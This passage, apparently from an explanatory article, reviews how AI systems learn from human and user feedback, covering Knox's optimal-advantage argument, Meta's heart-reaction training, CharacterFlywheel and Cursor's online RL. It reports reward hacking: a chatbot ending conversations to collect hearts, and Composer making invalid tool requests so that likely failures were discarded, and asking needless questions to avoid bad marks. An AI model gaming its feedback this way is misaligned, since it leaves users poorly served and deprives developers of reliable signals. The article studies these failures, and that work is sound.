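where the star means that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The advantage in COACH compares an action with what the agent usually does. This one compares it with the best it could do, so it is never above zero. A step towards the water scores 0. A step away scores −2, because the robot wastes that step and then another one to undo it. The clips now total 0 and −4, and putting these totals into the formula gives a 98 per cent chance that people choose the first.

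The fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best explain people's choices. If people judge by optimal advantage, those numbers will approximate optimal advantage, and a developer who treats them as rewards would be misinterpreting them.

If the numbers were exact, the misunderstanding would do no harm. The best action in every state would score 0 and every other action would score below 0, so no loop could add up to a positive total. The agent would do best by taking the highest-scoring action in each state, whatever its discount factor.

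Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores. Suppose every score is 1.2 too high. A step towards the water then scores 1.2 and a step away scores −0.8, so the robot gains 0.4 each time it steps back and forth. This is a positive circuit, even though no trainer praised too much. If every score is too low, each step becomes a punishment and the robot will end the task as soon as it can, even by failing.

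Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards to accumulate with agents that just took the top-scoring action. One did better than the other in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could tell which one from whether the task should end and whether the best available loop had a positive total. As a partial remedy, they included clips that continue past the end of the task, where the agent stays put and earns nothing. This moved the scores closer to the proper zero.

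The simulated judge followed the optimal-advantage rule by design, so these runs show only what would happen if people judged that way. As evidence that people do, the group relies on its own 2022 study, in which the rule explained a set of human preferences better than total reward did.

Their argument makes better sense of how developers fine-tune chatbots. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task and ignore the rest of the conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The program is the same whether the reward model predicts reward or optimal advantage, but the justification differs. If the model predicts reward, ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify, since a clarifying question might get little immediate reward but lead to a much better answer later. If it predicts optimal advantage, picking the top-scoring reply is correct, because the annotator has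 already considered what the reply will lead to.

It would also be following TAMER's rule and would share its weakness. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer rewards only immediate results. A Tetris trainer can often see what a move will lead to, but an annotator has much less information for judging how a reply will affect the rest of a conversation.

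The argument matters most for developers who want a model to plan across a whole conversation. If they keep the usual reward model and raise γ, the model might learn to prolong conversations or cut them short, depending on where the reward model's zero point happened to fall. Knox's group suggest learning a true reward function from preferences instead, but admit that their method would be hard to apply to language models. They ran no experiments on language models.

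### Hearts and goodbyes

Paid annotators may not want what a chatbot's users want. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) went back to learning from users, using the heart emoji that people could attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, whereas Cobot's users had responded to about one action in twenty. The researchers collected a million examples, increased the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They counted replies without a heart as negative examples, and so treated silence as mild disapproval, which TAMER had avoided.

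They then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, each version received at least a million prompts from users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
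| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues summarise the results as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

The goodbyes were *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. The researchers didn't see this repetition in the version with the lower weight, but both versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

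A heart on the last message may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the program credits only that message. Cobot had the same credit assignment problem with hugs. The resemblance appears to be a coincidence, since Han's paper cites neither Cobot nor TAMER and names recommendation systems, which learn from clicks and likes, as its inspiration. A later paper on learning from users' refinements, *Echo* (2026), cites both TAMER and Han's paper.

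A later Meta project used people's reactions less directly in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase *engagement*, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4 per cent in how much people used the characters. As a learning objective, engagement can still differ from what is good for the user, since a person may talk to a character more without being better off.

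Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, but decided not to use their predictions directly as a reward. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and the team connected this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. The team did use predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select good replies as training examples.

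Version 12 showed that annotators' preferences can mislead a model too. On prompts from users, the reward model preferred Version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. But engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. They may be right, but they base this threshold on a handful of releases.

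### Learning from programmers as they work

The makers of Cursor, a code editor, train more directly on what users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

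0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make one only when p is above 25 per cent.

The Tab model is closer to Cobot than to RLHF. It learns from live users by a policy gradient method, has no separate reward model, and can stay silent. It gets much more feedback than Cobot did, because it handles over 400 million requests a day. The developers could release a new version and collect its data within two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

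Cursor's developers later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

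Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad marks. In one case, the developers had at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. TAMER could safely skip moments without feedback because a Tetris agent, unlike Composer, had no way to escape its trainer's judgement.

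The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't punished for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbots, trained on heart reactions, had learned to ask fewer questions. Both changes depended on whether a question was likely to score better than the alternative, not on whether the user needed to be asked.

Cursor's developers argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users are harder to satisfy than a benchmark and each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. But they discovered through monitoring that the model was asking too many questions, and they warn that its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't caught this, so the protection still depends on someone monitoring the right metric.

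Other researchers are trying to train models on what users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed collection of users' comments from real conversations and left continuous learning from live users as a next step. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, comparing the model's original reply with how the model would have replied if it had already seen that message. If a user answers "I meant the other file", the model can learn which file to open, whereas a thumbs-down would only indicate that something was wrong.
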